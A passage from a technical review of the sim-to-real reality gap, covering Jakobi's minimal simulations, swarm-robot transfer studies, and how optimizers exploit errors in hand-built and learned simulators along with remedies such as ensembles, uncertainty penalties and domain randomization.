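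Jakobi added no random variation to this simulator, so the walker supports minimal simulation but doesn't test the claim about noise. It shows that designers can also deal with a simulator's errors by arranging them so that exploiting them gives no advantage. To do this, they must know in advance what good behaviour looks like. Jakobi acknowledges that for many robots the relevant dynamics may not be obvious beforehand, or may not differ clearly from the other dynamics.

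### How much accuracy the method still needs

Jakobi's boldest claim about simulators built by his method is that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are". The claim is hard to refute because, if a controller fails on the robot, a defender can always reply that the designer left out some necessary variation. Jakobi partly accepts this, and presents the hypothesis as a methodology to judge by its results, not a statement that an experiment could prove true or false.

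His own simulators also had to model a few important facts correctly. The maze simulator would have failed if the infrared sensors had reached 30 cm, because the robot would have detected the junction long before reaching it. The vision simulator depended on the walls looking darker than the shapes under nearly every combination of lamps. The method reduces the number of facts a designer needs, but those facts still have to be true, and the random ranges have to include the real robot's values or come close enough.

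To make the implementation aspects unreliable, the designer first has to find them, which Jakobi considers the hardest part. A careful person can read 300 lines of code and list every arbitrary choice in them. Doing the same for a general physics engine would be much harder, and most of the exploits in the case reports used errors that nobody had thought to look for.

If the base set is too small, the simulator leaves out something the task needs, and adding randomness can't make up for it. Jakobi left momentum out of the Khepera simulator because the robot is small and light, but he had to include it for the heavy gantry. Too much randomness can also stop good controllers from evolving, as happened with the first networks he tried on the gantry task, but this failure is visible before anyone runs the robot.

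Critics such as Matarić and Cliff had argued that simulators for complex robots would become too slow or too difficult to build. Jakobi replied that how fast a simulator runs and how hard it is to build depend on the base set, not on the behaviour. A maze with dozens of junctions and a light signal for each would need hardly any more code than a maze with one. This answers the objection well for navigation, but less well for a task such as fitting a key into a lock, where the base set includes contact forces that physics engines compute poorly.

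### What later researchers made of it

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that simulating noise realistically requires more than matching its standard deviation. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise, but when Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart, their readings often rose and fell together. The correlation was 85% with a bulb two feet away and 98% in a dim room.

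To imitate this, Meeden added one random error shared by all the sensors and another drawn separately for each. If both are uniformly distributed, with maximum sizes $d$ and $i$, the correlation between two sensors is

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + i^2}.$$

Correlated noise could matter a lot to a controller like the 1995 light-seeker, which moved forward only when two readings rose together. In the example with the made-up threshold, two sensors with perfectly correlated noise at the ordinary level would cross it together about every four seconds, about as often as two sensors with independent noise at double that level.

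Meeden evolved controllers that turned a Khepera robot towards a light, first in simulation and then on the robot, with ten repetitions for each kind of noise. At a total noise level of 5%, combining shared and separate noise gave a small but statistically significant benefit, with final scores on the robot averaging 0.795, compared with 0.763 for separate noise alone. The difference immediately after transfer to the robot was not significant, and at 10% noise the two methods performed similarly.

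Meeden thought Jakobi's minimal simulations were promising but saw a drawback that Jakobi had also recognized. Robots can't evolve to use a helpful feature of the world that the designer left out of the simulation or randomized. This prevents accidents like the evolved radio, but also unexpected solutions that would have worked anywhere.

Later summaries sometimes do not distinguish between the two kinds of randomness. Muratore and colleagues describe the early approach as minimal models with independent noise added to sensors and actuators, but Jakobi warned that steady noise of that kind was not enough. His variation between trials is closer to domain randomization, which trains a policy on many randomly drawn versions of a simulator.

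Researchers still use the more cautious lesson of the 1995 experiment. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), an evolutionary study of small wheeled robots, cites the experiment as showing that careful validation and adequate noise reduce the reality gap. The team rebuilt its robot in a full physics engine and checked each component before using it.

Neither lesson has solved the problem in general. IRIDIA, a research centre in Brussels, reports a comparison of the most popular methods for evolving neural networks to control robot swarms. Most did well in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them practically disappeared and all the results were unsatisfactory. Good scores in simulation were therefore still a poor guide to performance on real robots. This doesn't refute Jakobi, because the comparison tested ways of evolving controllers, not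 ways of building simulators.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, drew a similar conclusion from their work on walking robots. They tried three physics engines, and all of them led to problems on real hardware. Evolution often found robots that "exploded", breaking their simulated joints so that the main body flew off at high speed. They doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. Their group had more success using a few tests on the real robot to learn which simulated behaviours to trust.

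One proposal is for future simulators to report a confidence estimate with each score. One way to do this is to run the same controller many times with different values for uncertain quantities such as friction, and measure how much its score varies. This would use Jakobi's variation between trials to test controllers instead of training them. It would catch a gait that works only at one level of friction, but it would assign high confidence to an exploit that works equally well in every run.

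## Experiments that check controllers outside the training simulator

Adding noise to a simulator may discourage exploitation, but it doesn't show whether a particular controller will work on a robot. Some researchers therefore measure the transfer loss during or after the search by running a few controllers on the real robot, or many in a second simulator that differs from the one used for training.

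### Learning from a few real trials

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, used real trials to steer the search. They suspected that a high simulated score and good transfer often conflict, because the best-scoring controllers tend to exploit badly modelled physics. They therefore gave their evolutionary algorithm two objectives:

$$\text{maximize } J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimize } \hat D(\pi).$$

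Here $D(\pi)$ measures how far the robot's real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour, and $\hat D(\pi)$ is a prediction of it. The algorithm keeps a controller unless another is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one, rather than adding the objectives together. Suppose three walkers score 100, 70 and 60 in simulation, with predicted disagreements of 50, 5 and 10. The algorithm drops the third, which is worse than the second on both, and keeps the other two. The engineer can then choose the walker that scores 70 and will probably behave in reality much as it does in simulation.

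Measuring $D$ for every candidate would take as many real trials as evolving the controllers on the robot. Instead, a surrogate model predicts it. The surrogate is a fast approximation fitted to the few controllers that the researchers have tried on the robot. If a new controller moves in simulation much like one that transferred well, the surrogate predicts low disagreement. During the search, the researchers run more controllers on the robot and update the surrogate.

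Koos and colleagues tested this approach on a navigation task with an e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across, and on a walking task with a four-legged robot that had eight powered joints. They compared it with a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's, a local search, and two methods that optimized on the real robot. On both tasks, their approach found controllers that worked well on the robot after only about ten physical experiments.

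Ten trials leave most behaviours untested, and the optimizer can exploit the surrogate's errors too. Because it searches for low predicted disagreement, it favours controllers whose disagreement the surrogate underestimates, another case of the optimizer's curse. Further trials help if they test the kinds of controller that the search currently favours.

A surrogate can also miss an exploit if it is given only a summary of the behaviour. If it compares walkers by speed and body height, it can't distinguish a physically possible gait from one with the same speed and height in which the shin passes through the thigh. A surrogate may also steer the search away from good controllers. Jakobi's maze controller succeeded in all its real trials, but a measure of disagreement might have penalized it because the simulator contained no junction. Ligot and Birattari (2022) point out in *On Using Simulation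 to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* that the surrogate is specific to one task, so a new task requires new trials.

### Rank reversals in robot swarms

Much of the evidence on testing outside the training simulator comes from swarms, groups of simple robots that work together without central control. Researchers often use an optimizer to decide what each robot should do, because it is hard to work out which individual behaviors will make the group behave as intended.

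Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) compared two methods for designing robot controllers in simulation. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Vanilla assembles a program from six handwritten behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and six handwritten conditions for switching between them. The tasks were gathering in one place and foraging. EvoStick scored higher in simulation, but Vanilla scored higher on a swarm of 20 real e-puck robots.

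A reversal like this does more harm than an equal drop for every controller, which would still leave the best one on top. If controller 1 beats controller 2 in simulation, the order reverses in reality exactly when the difference in their transfer losses exceeds the difference in their simulated scores:

$$L(\pi_1) - L(\pi_2) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_1) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_2).$$

A small advantage in simulation is therefore easy to overturn.

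In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) at IRIDIA studied the same problem on a larger scale, with disappointing results. They tested nine methods for evolving neural networks: EvoStick, two versions each of CMA-ES and xNES, and four versions of NEAT. CMA-ES and xNES draw networks from a probability distribution and shift it towards the ones that score well, while NEAT also evolves the connections between nodes. For comparison, they added Chocolate, which uses the same parts as Vanilla with a better optimizer, and RandomWalk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

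The five missions were to gather on one of two black areas, gather on a home area, carry imaginary items to a nest, crowd into a shelter, and pass through a gate in the right direction. Each optimizing method had 200,000 simulation runs per design and produced ten controllers for each mission. These methods all trained with simulated noise and random starting conditions, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

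In simulation, the evolved networks generally did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the real robots, they all did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk, and the small differences between the nine methods disappeared. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by less, and RandomWalk's stayed about the same. The paper scales each mission's scores so that 1 is the best result any method achieved on real robots, and many simulated scores were above 1.

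Watching the robots suggested two reasons. Simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The real robots also differed slightly from one another, so the orderly circles seen in simulation became squashed and irregular. Both problems grew worse as robots crowded together.

RandomWalk's steady scores, which Hasselmann and colleagues treat as evidence that the simulator is reasonably faithful, support that conclusion only for robots that wander and turn away from obstacles. Such robots spend little time pressed against a wall, so RandomWalk hardly tests the friction that seems to have caused trouble for the evolved networks. Chocolate's results are better evidence because its robots had to gather in the same places.

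### A second simulator in place of the robot

In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) tested the common explanation that such drops occur because reality is more complex than any simulator. They designed controllers on one simulation model and then ran them on another, which they called a pseudo-reality. If scores dropped and rankings reversed there too, greater complexity would not be necessary to explain the effect.

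Their two models, A and B, ran in the same program and differed only in their noise settings. In later experiments they drew the second model at random from a range of settings:

| Noise | Model A | Model B | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Obstacle sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
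| Floor sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The biggest change was to the light sensors. Their readings run from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.9 can hide most of the signal.

Both the drops and the reversal appeared. The supplement to Ligot and Birattari's *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* reports that EvoStick's foraging controllers, designed on model A, scored significantly lower on model B. The researchers had chosen B by trial and error to reproduce the results from real robots, so its success shows only that such a model exists. The random models gave similar results, so the finding depends less on that choice.

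Model B adds no physical detail to model A, so it is not more complex in that sense, but it is noisier, and about 97% of its range for the light sensors lies above model A's value. Model B may simply have been harder, especially for foraging robots that use a light to find their nest. Extra difficulty could explain a general drop in performance, but it would not by itself explain why the neural networks lost more than the modular programs.

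Ligot and Birattari's 2022 study tested whether B was also closer to reality by designing controllers on each model and running all 80 on real swarms. Chocolate's controllers lost an average of 29% of their simulated score when designed on A and 25% when designed on B. EvoStick's lost 81% and 86%, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap for both methods, so designing on B gave no clear benefit. A second model can therefore expose fragile controllers even if it is no better to train on.

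### Predicting the scores of 1,021 controllers

A stronger test of model B is whether it predicts results that nobody used to choose it. For this, Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. All had scores from real e-pucks, and all came from model A. The researchers ran them again on A, on B and on random models, and measured each prediction's error as

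$$\left(\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2.$$

They also checked how often each model correctly predicted which of two controllers did better in reality, using 43,520 pairs. Some pairs had two controllers of the same kind, such as two evolved networks, and others had two different kinds, drawn from evolved networks, modular programs and human designs.

| Model used for testing | Median error | Right choice, all pairs | Right choice, same kind | Right choice, different kinds |
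|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (used for design) | 1.00 | 47% | 45% | 51% |
| B | 0.26 | 54% | 46% | 67% |
| One random model | 0.41 | 51% | 45% | 60% |

An error of 1.00 means that the prediction was off by as much as the real score, and 0.26 means that it was off by about half the real score. For evolved networks alone, model A's median error was almost 26, which means that a prediction that was too high, as most were for these networks, was about six times the real score. Model B's median error for the same networks was 1, so its typical prediction was still about double the real score. The two models did almost equally well for modular programs and human designs.

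The rankings improved less than the scores. Using model A to pick the better controller worked slightly less often than chance. Model B did clearly better only when the two controllers were of different kinds, where the real differences were larger. The rankings were hard to predict partly because most controllers had only one real trial, so even a perfect prediction of average performance would sometimes disagree with the recorded winner. Averaged over all pairs, the controllers chosen using model A scored 26% lower in reality than the better controller in each pair, and those chosen using model B scored 22% lower.

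Running a controller on 50 random models and taking the median score reduced the median error from 0.41 to about 0.30, but adding more models brought no further improvement. The distance between the first and second models barely correlated with prediction accuracy, so the experiment shows little about how different a second simulator should be.

Other researchers have used the method as a cheaper substitute for robot trials. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* reports ten scores for each controller on its design model and ten on a noisier pseudo-reality. Ligot and Birattari's results suggest that this kind of test is reasonable for spotting a fragile design method but poor for choosing between two similar controllers.

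### Flexibility and overfitting

The researchers in Brussels explain these results by analogy with the bias-variance trade-off in machine learning. Suppose a model learns from a random set of examples and then predicts a quantity whose true value is $y$. Its prediction $\hat y$ depends on which examples it received, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y] - y\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - \mathbb{E}[\hat y])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

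If $y$ is 9, a rigid model that always predicts 5 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A flexible model that predicts 4 or 14 with equal probability is right on average, but its variance is 25. The rigid model is better here, although the flexible one can fit any given set of examples more closely.

In the analogy, the simulator corresponds to the examples. A neural network can produce many more behaviours than a program built from twelve parts, so it can fit the simulator's peculiarities more closely. Francesca's doctoral thesis suggests that the "excessive representational power" of evolved controllers could explain why they transfer badly. Francesca and colleagues chose Vanilla's restrictions with this in mind, and Chocolate has the same ones.

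Chocolate's success fits the explanation but could have another cause. People wrote its parts, and they may have chosen behaviours that work on real robots, such as ways of avoiding walls. A small set of badly chosen parts might transfer no better than a neural network. The comparison among the networks also gives the explanation little support. The single-layer networks had 50 adjustable weights and those with a hidden layer had 353, yet they performed similarly on the robots. However, all of them did little better than a random walk, so the larger networks had little room to do worse.

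A better test keeps the controller's flexibility fixed and varies the amount of optimization. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues ran EvoStick 30 times on the gathering task (*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, 2016). They saved each run's best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 rounds of evolution, then tested each network once in simulation and once on 20 real robots. Between rounds 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation but fell on the real robots, and both changes were statistically significant.

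This is direct evidence that more optimization can worsen the real result while improving the simulated score. It comes from one method and one task, and four checkpoints are too few to show exactly where the decline began. Each round used 1,000 simulation runs, so the 200,000 runs in the 2021 comparison correspond to about 200 rounds of EvoStick. If the same pattern holds in the other missions, stopping earlier might have reduced the drop. Hasselmann and colleagues consider early stopping promising but say it needs more research.

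The analogy has the same limit as the earlier comparison with overfitting, because the real world is not another random draw from a family of simulators. Limiting a controller's flexibility leaves it fewer ways to exploit a simulator, but it may still find exploits that need only simple behaviour, such as falling off the edge of a badly modelled floor.

### Flaws that both simulators share

The transfer loss of a controller designed in simulator A and tested in simulator B splits into two parts:

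$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)}_{\text{measured}} + \underbrace{J_B(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)}_{\text{unknown}}.$$

The measured part of the loss can expose a flaw that only the first simulator has. Sims's twitching swimmers would have slowed down in a simulator that integrated their motion accurately. But if both simulators treat a hollow mug as solid, a robot can balance an object on the mug's open top in either one. The measured part is then zero, and the whole loss is unknown.

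Models A and B and all the random models use the same physics, including the friction that Hasselmann and colleagues suspect caused the clusters, so they have more in common than most pairs of simulators would. Model B still predicted large drops for the evolved networks, probably because controllers that fail under one change of conditions often fail under others too. A controller that exploited the low friction and coped well with noise would pass the test on B but get stuck on the real robots. *Identifying the reality gap between abstract and realistic models* (2018) varied more than the noise, comparing the evolved behaviours of simulated Kilobots, another small swarm robot, in two models with different levels of detail.

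Some of the 2026 papers on learned simulators include similar checks. In the audit of learned simulators for the ANYmal robot, some policies hardly ever fell in training but always fell when run in a physics engine. Bohlinger and Peters also trained their humanoid policies in a learned simulator and then scored them in a physics engine, MuJoCo. Because MuJoCo had produced the learned simulator's training data, this check can reveal what the neural network learned wrongly, but not errors in MuJoCo itself.

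A second simulator can also make a good controller look bad. If a controller scores 50 in A, 10 in B and 45 on the robot, the fault is in B, and an engineer who trusts B will wrongly reject the controller. A low score in B is best treated as a reason to look at what the controller does there or to try it on the robot.

The check also loses value when an optimizer uses it. Ligot and Birattari suggest that designers could use scores from a second model to decide when to stop a search, or to remove fragile candidates during it. This would probably improve the controllers, but the search would favour any that exploit flaws common to both models, so their scores in B would no longer be an independent test. An engineer who uses B to select controllers needs a third simulator or a real robot for the final measurement. Ligot and Birattari expect simulated predictors to reduce the number of robot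 trials without replacing them. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, also describes using simulation during development and real-world tests for validation.

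## Experiments with learned simulators

When Ligot and Birattari compared two simulators of a robot swarm, they knew how the simulators differed because they had chosen the settings. The errors of a learned simulator instead depend on which situations happened to appear in its training data. Researchers can study these errors conveniently by treating a video game or a physics engine as the real environment, training a network to imitate it, and scoring every policy in both.

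### Training a network to predict the next state

Training starts with recordings of an agent acting in the real environment. Record $i$ contains a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the state that followed, $s_i'$. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, adjusted a network's weights $\phi$ to minimize its average squared error over all $n$ records:

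$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \hat f_\phi(s_i, a_i) - s_i' \big\|^2,$$

where $\hat f_\phi(s_i, a_i)$ is the predicted next state. To simulate an episode, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

The sum covers only recorded transitions. If a walking robot never leaned more than 20 degrees in the recordings, the network's error on the data is the same whether it predicts that a robot leaning 40 degrees will fall or spring upright. Some of its predictions in such unfamiliar states will favour the agent, and an optimizer will keep the policies that benefit from them. Kurutach and colleagues point out that held-out data, the usual protection against overfitting, does not solve this problem. The held-out records come from the same situations as the training records, while the optimizer steers the policy towards situations with few or no records.

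One experiment used a simulated swimming robot, with MuJoCo as the real environment and a single network as the learned simulator. By the end of each round of policy training, the predicted return had risen and the real return had fallen. Researchers call this problem model exploitation, and the survey *World Models* (2026) still describes it as a central concern. The survey adds that methods that use the network's gradients to improve the policy can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to the network's errors.

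### Fireballs that never came

The best-known experiment on this problem, from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), used the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can only step left, step right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 over 100 episodes.

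Their system had three components:

- V, a network that compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers
- M, a network with a memory that predicts the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies
- C, a small controller that chooses actions from a weighted sum of its inputs

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a vision model (V) and a predictive memory model (M) on 10,000 episodes of random play. They then used CMA-ES to evolve a controller (C) entirely inside M, and ran it in the real game.

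In early experiments, the controller, C, found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned model, M, from shooting during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, C's movements made it disappear. The real game doesn't work this way. M had only learned what usually follows random movements, and C's movements led to states where M's predictions were wrong.

The controller, C, could also read M's memory, or hidden state, which supplied 1,024 of the 1,088 numbers C received at each step. The other 64 came from the compressed frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. This access made it easier for the optimizer to find movements that pushed M into a favourable state. In the real game, M still runs to supply these inputs, but it does not affect the monsters.

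### Scores inside the model and in the game

M gives probabilities for different outcomes, such as a monster shooting or waiting, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. At a low temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. The figures after ± are standard deviations:

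| Temperature | Score inside M | Score in the real game | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier score on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

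At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in M failed to shoot no matter what the agent did, so the result does not depend on a clever exploit. Nearly every policy would have scored close to the maximum. The optimizer therefore had almost no basis for choosing among them, and the resulting controller did about as well as random play.

As the temperature rose from 0.50 to 1.15, the score inside M fell by more than half and the score in the real game rose more than fivefold. The real game stayed the same throughout, so the higher scores there mean the controllers had improved. The fall inside M proves little by itself, because extra randomness makes fireballs harder to dodge for any policy.

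This is stronger evidence than a typical case report. Ha and Schmidhuber varied only one factor, so it probably caused the differences. They also measured scores both inside M and in the real game, so readers can calculate the transfer loss. An engineer who saw only the scores inside M would have picked the controller trained at 0.10, which did worst in the real game.

The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so luck in training may explain some of the difference between neighbouring temperatures. Finding the best temperature required scores from the real game. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller settled on a more cautious strategy and scored lower.

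Even at the best temperature, 1.15, M was a crude simulator that could not track the number of monsters in the room. The controller trained at that temperature still beat the best earlier score. As in Jakobi's maze experiment, the simulator only had to reproduce accurately the features that the controller used.

### Ensembles of networks

Three other remedies date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers tested them mostly on small simulated robots, with MuJoCo as the real environment.

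Kurutach and colleagues trained several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights and presenting the data in a different order. The networks' predictions therefore tended to be similar where data were plentiful and to differ elsewhere. For each simulated step, the program picked one network at random to make the prediction. If an exploit works in only one of five networks, it succeeds on a fifth of the steps. An exploit that needs ten such steps in a row succeeds about once in ten million attempts.

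The researchers also used the ensemble to decide when to end each round of policy training, stopping soon after fewer than 70% of its networks predicted further improvement.

Performance improved as the number of networks increased from one to 5, 10 and 20, especially on robots with more complicated dynamics. The policies performed as well as those trained directly in the environment, but needed only about a hundredth of the data. Averaging the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting on the Half Cheetah robot, probably because an average is another fixed simulator with its own errors. An ensemble also offers little protection against an error that all its networks share. For example, if no recording shows the robot falling, they may all predict that it stays up.

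### Short rollouts from real states

Prediction errors build up over an episode because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore started simulated episodes, or rollouts, from states recorded in the real environment and ran them for only $k$ steps.

They derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below the return estimated this way. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, $\varepsilon_m$ the network's one-step error in the states the policy now visits, and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. Their limit simplifies to

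$$2 r_{\max} \left[ \frac{\gamma^{k} \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\, \varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma} \right].$$

Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because less of the estimate then depends on where the old policy went. They increase the second, because the network makes more predictions. Adding a step to a rollout of length $k$ tightens the limit only if

$$\varepsilon_m < \gamma^{k} \varepsilon_\pi.$$

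If the network's error is larger than the change in the policy, the best length is zero, which means not using the network.

On a simulated one-legged hopper, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the network was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On the four-legged Ant, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a standard method without a learned simulator after 3 million.

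Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly by comparing a trained policy's returns in the learned simulator with its returns in MuJoCo. For the hopper, the two were highly correlated. Across the robots, the learned simulator tended to predict returns that were too low, whereas exploitation would make them too high. The method also used an ensemble, so short rollouts may not fully explain this result.

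The approach is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it and recommends keeping some real data in every update as an anchor, even when there is 5 to 20 times as much simulated data.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Sometimes engineers have a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, for instance because trials are dangerous. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this case by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

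$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the learned simulator's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Their proof starts from the exact formula for transfer loss given earlier. If $u$ never underestimates the error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the simulator cannot exceed its real return. An optimizer then gains nothing by seeking out errors, because each one costs at least as much as it adds to the score.

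In one test, the recordings showed the simulated Ant learning to run straight ahead, but the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The policy trained with the penalty earned an average real return of 2,531, compared with 14 for Janner and colleagues' method, which has no penalty. The best recorded episode would have earned 2,312 on the new task, so the penalty did not prevent the policy from outperforming its data.

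The penalized method had a higher average score than the method without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where the penalized method scored 23.7 and the other scored 56.0. Imitating the recordings scored 111.9 on that dataset.

The guarantee depends on $u$, which nobody can calculate exactly. Yu and colleagues estimated it using the largest uncertainty predicted by any network in an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If all the networks are wrong about a state but predict low uncertainty, the penalty there is small. Because of the optimizer's curse, an optimizer will also tend to favour policies that visit states where the estimate of $u$ is too low.

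Choosing the size of the penalty involves a trade-off that also arises in newer systems, some of which filter simulated experience by how reliable the model is in each situation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict filter throws away useful experience, while a loose one lets in states the model cannot predict.

### Imagined successes in video models

The newest learned simulators generate video. Researchers use them to improve vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The policy chooses a movement, the video model generates the frames that should follow, and often another network judges from those frames whether the robot has completed the task. Video models can also simulate games. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes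 Dreamer 4, an agent that practised Minecraft inside a video model trained largely on existing recordings.

Learned simulators can show a robot succeeding with actions that would fail in reality. In one example from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the video model generated a successful grasp, but the grasp failed when the robot carried it out. The network that detects success can classify the video correctly and still reward a movement that fails on the real robot. Training then makes that movement more likely.

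Learned simulators can wrongly predict that a robot will succeed, partly because people mostly record robots succeeding. *VLAW* (2026) calls this over-optimism. A model trained on few recordings of dropped cups may show the robot still holding a cup after the gripper has opened too soon.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this error. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, then carried them out to see which failed. On a set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, they tested a released model that predicts both future images and the value of a sequence of movements. It gave 79% of 484 failures a value above 0.5, on a scale where a failure should get 0. On average, it rated successes and failures almost the same.

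No optimizer had searched for these errors, so they are not exploits. But training a policy on such values would barely favor movements that work, much as with the Doom controller at the lowest temperature. Video models used only to score policies have a similar bias, which *GroundedDream* (2026) found was largest for weaker policies.

### Fresh data from the policy being trained

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment and retrain the simulator on what happens. In *World Models* (2018), the longer version of their Doom paper, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this cycle for harder tasks. Kurutach et al. and Janner et al. also collected new data throughout training.

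Jiang and colleagues used the same idea with a video model. They trained it on 1,500 episodes from the starting policy, improved the policy inside it, collected 1,000 more episodes with the improved policy, and updated the model. They also started some simulated episodes near points where the policy had failed, so the model had fewer frames to predict before the decisive moment.

LIBERO served as the real environment for testing the policies. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, the new method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that had the same total of 2,500 episodes but trained its video model only once, reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, WMPO stayed at 13.8% while the new method reached 35.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning in LIBERO, with the same number of episodes and no learned simulator, averaged 44.6%.

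Training with an imperfect video model can therefore make better use of limited data than direct training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh data, because Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model. Success rates in LIBERO also do not show how much the video model overstated the policies' scores. The audit of learned simulators for the ANYmal robot, which measured scores both inside and outside the learned simulators, showed how large such an overstatement can be.

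Updating the simulator from time to time also leaves errors uncorrected between updates. In *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to Jiang and colleagues' system, the video model stays fixed during each phase of policy training, so the optimizer can exploit any error it finds until the phase ends.

The kind of data matters, as well as how recent it is. Xu and colleagues retrained their model on the altered demonstrations, including those that had still succeeded. In four runs, the share of failures it overrated fell to between 30% and 43%. The average difference between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 when they retrained the model on the same number of new failures from the policy's own attempts. This is probably because an altered demonstration and its original begin in the same situation and end differently, so the model can learn which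 movements changed the outcome.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the predicted images of a physical robot arm's failed attempts looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. The predictions looked more like a success in 90% of cases after retraining on successful demonstrations alone, compared with 33% after retraining with the altered demonstrations.

A model can also appear less optimistic just by predicting failure more often. On another set of LIBERO tasks, the retrained model overrated only 2.5% of failures, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures, so a policy could learn almost nothing from it.

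*Rollback* (2026) tests for false successes by replaying the recorded movements from eight failed attempts by a real robot, five times each, in a video model updated with real data. The network that judges success classified none of the 40 replays as successful. This is encouraging, but the data used for the update included those eight attempts. Replaying fixed movements is also a much easier test than training a policy, which keeps changing its movements in response to the score.

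Results from complete training runs are mixed. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, so errors in the model did not cancel the benefit. But *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a decline in performance when reproducing VLAW's method, which alternates between updating the video model and improving the policy. In response, the researchers checked whether each simulated episode showed progress on the task and whether the motion in the video matched the movements the policy had chosen before using it for training. The second check is needed because a video can show a successful grasp even if the policy's commands would have moved the arm somewhere else, and training on it would then teach the policy the wrong commands.

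## Domain randomization in proofs and experiments

Training in an ensemble of learned simulators makes it harder for an optimizer to exploit the errors of any one network. Domain randomization applies the same idea to hand-written simulators by changing their settings between episodes, much as Jakobi did between trials in the 1990s.

### The procedure

Engineers list the parameters they are unsure of, such as masses, friction and delays, and choose a range or probability distribution for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws new values and runs the policy in the resulting simulator. The optimizer looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws,

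$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big],$$

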